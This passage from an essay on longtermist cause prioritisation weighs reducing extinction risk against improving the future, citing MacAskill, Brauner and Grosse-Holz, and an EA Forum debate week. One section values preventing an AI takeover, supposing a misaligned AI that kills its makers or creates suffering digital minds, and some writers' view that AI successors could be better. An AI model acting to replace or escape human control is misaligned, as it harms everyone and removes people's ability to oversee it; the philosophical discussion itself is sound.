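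MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the figure of 10% could be right even if people are rich, free and happy, because the value of a future may be more like a product than a sum, so one serious flaw can ruin it. If five things each go 80% right, the product is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. People might end environmental destruction and poverty and still lose most of the possible value because they mistreat digital minds or misunderstand what makes a life go well.

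*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the product runs from zero to one and therefore leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. That is a real limitation, but including them strengthens the case for improvement. Take the 70% chance of +10 and the 30% chance of −20 again, with an 80% chance of survival:

| Change | If the future is worth +1 on average | If it is worth −0.5 on average |
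|---|---|---|
| Raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points | +0.1 | −0.05 |
| Move 10 percentage points from the bad future to the good one | +2.4 | +2.4 |

Moving 10 percentage points of probability from a future worth −20 to one worth +10 gains 0.1 × 30 = 3 units if people survive, or 2.4 after allowing for the 20% chance that they don't. The gain is the same in both columns, so a donor can try to improve the future without first knowing whether it is good on average, although someone who works only on survival does need to know that.

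The table compares changes of the same size, which may not be equally hard to make. MacAskill calls this the strongest objection to his view and is not confident that improving the future should come before survival. We have some idea how to prevent a pandemic, but it is much harder to make people a thousand years from now kinder. Unless values or institutions become fixed, later generations may undo any improvement.

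The EA Forum, a website for people interested in doing the most good, held *Existential Choices Debate Week* on this disagreement from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users voted on whether one more person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction than by improving futures in which "we" survive.

In the *Discussion Thread*, where users explained their votes, several supporters of preventing extinction said it was easier to achieve. One pointed out that what someone a century ago considered a good future would probably look bad today, whereas most moral views favour keeping humanity alive. Another voter, who preferred to improve the future, thought survival was probably good but called the historical record ambiguous. Others thought the far future would be bad on average and saw no benefit in making it more likely.

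The voter who distrusts old visions of the future has a good point, but mainly against imposing a detailed plan. MacAskill also rejects such plans. He would rather reach a state with little danger of catastrophe, many moral views and few irreversible decisions, so that people can keep correcting their mistakes. The history of lead and CFCs supports that aim, because someone who could not have named the right chemical in 1920 could still have supported independent research and rules that were easy to change.

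Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that efforts to prevent a pandemic or nuclear war reduce the risk of extinction and also prevent disasters that people would survive but that might leave them poorer, more violent and more reckless with new technology. They estimate that this second, long-term benefit is about half the benefit of avoiding extinction. Climate work might have a smaller benefit of the same kind, if people are more willing to cooperate in a less damaged world.

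### If AI replaces people

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation, at least for millions of years. If we ignore wild animals, the future without people is worth about zero, so the expected value of survival is the value of the human future. An AI that killed everyone might remain, build factories and settle space. The value of preventing that is the value of the human future minus the value of what the AI would do.

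| Human future | AI's future | Value of preventing the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −5 | +6 |
| +1 | +3 | −2 |
| −2 | −5 | +3 |

These invented figures leave out the deaths of everyone alive at the time, which would be a terrible loss whatever followed. The last row represents the view of someone who expects humanity to do more harm than good. That person still has a strong reason to prevent an AI takeover, because the AI would do more harm than people would, but has no such long-term reason to deflect an asteroid.

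Another species on Earth, or aliens, might also eventually take people's place, but that is less certain. If people would do 10 units of harm in space, and there is a 20% chance that others would replace them, the others would have to do more than 50 units of harm for human survival to result in less expected harm.

One argument that AI successors would be worse is that a misaligned AI might create enormous numbers of digital minds to do its work and not care whether they suffered. Most people who eat factory-farmed chicken would prefer the bird to have had a decent life, and that preference has produced some welfare laws. An AI without that preference would have no reason to pass such laws. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all moral views would rather have people's values shape the future than arbitrary values.

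But AI successors could be better than us. They would not need meat, and they might feel content, understand more and quarrel less. Some writers whose main concern is suffering tentatively suggest that even an uncontrolled AI would cause slightly less of it than people would. An AI might also feel nothing itself but create or harm other beings that do feel. Nobody has good evidence about which of these possibilities is right, and we could not run a trial in which AI replaced us.

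Some successors to humanity might not count as human survival. Mogensen describes a future with no human bodies but billions of minds that began as scans of human brains. Someone who wants to conserve what exists now may accept these minds only if they still resemble us, while someone who cares about good values could accept very strange descendants, provided they had changed for reasons we could endorse. Both would probably reject an AI that killed its makers.

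In the Existential Choices debate, a footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that began on Earth, so if an AI replaced everyone and carried on, that might not count as extinction. One voter therefore argued that work on AI risk was almost entirely about improving the future, even where every human would die. Another ignored the footnote because it contradicted the ordinary meaning of extinction. The organisers later suggested that a world containing only AI without consciousness or moral value should count as extinct.

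The donor's gift to AI safety could therefore support either side of the debate. If it keeps people in control, it prevents them from being replaced, but it also leaves them free to treat digital minds as they have treated farm animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that even a little concern would prevent much of the suffering, because owners could probably avoid most of it and still get most of the work done. However, most of the world's laying hens still live in cages, although letting them out adds only a few pence to the price of an egg.
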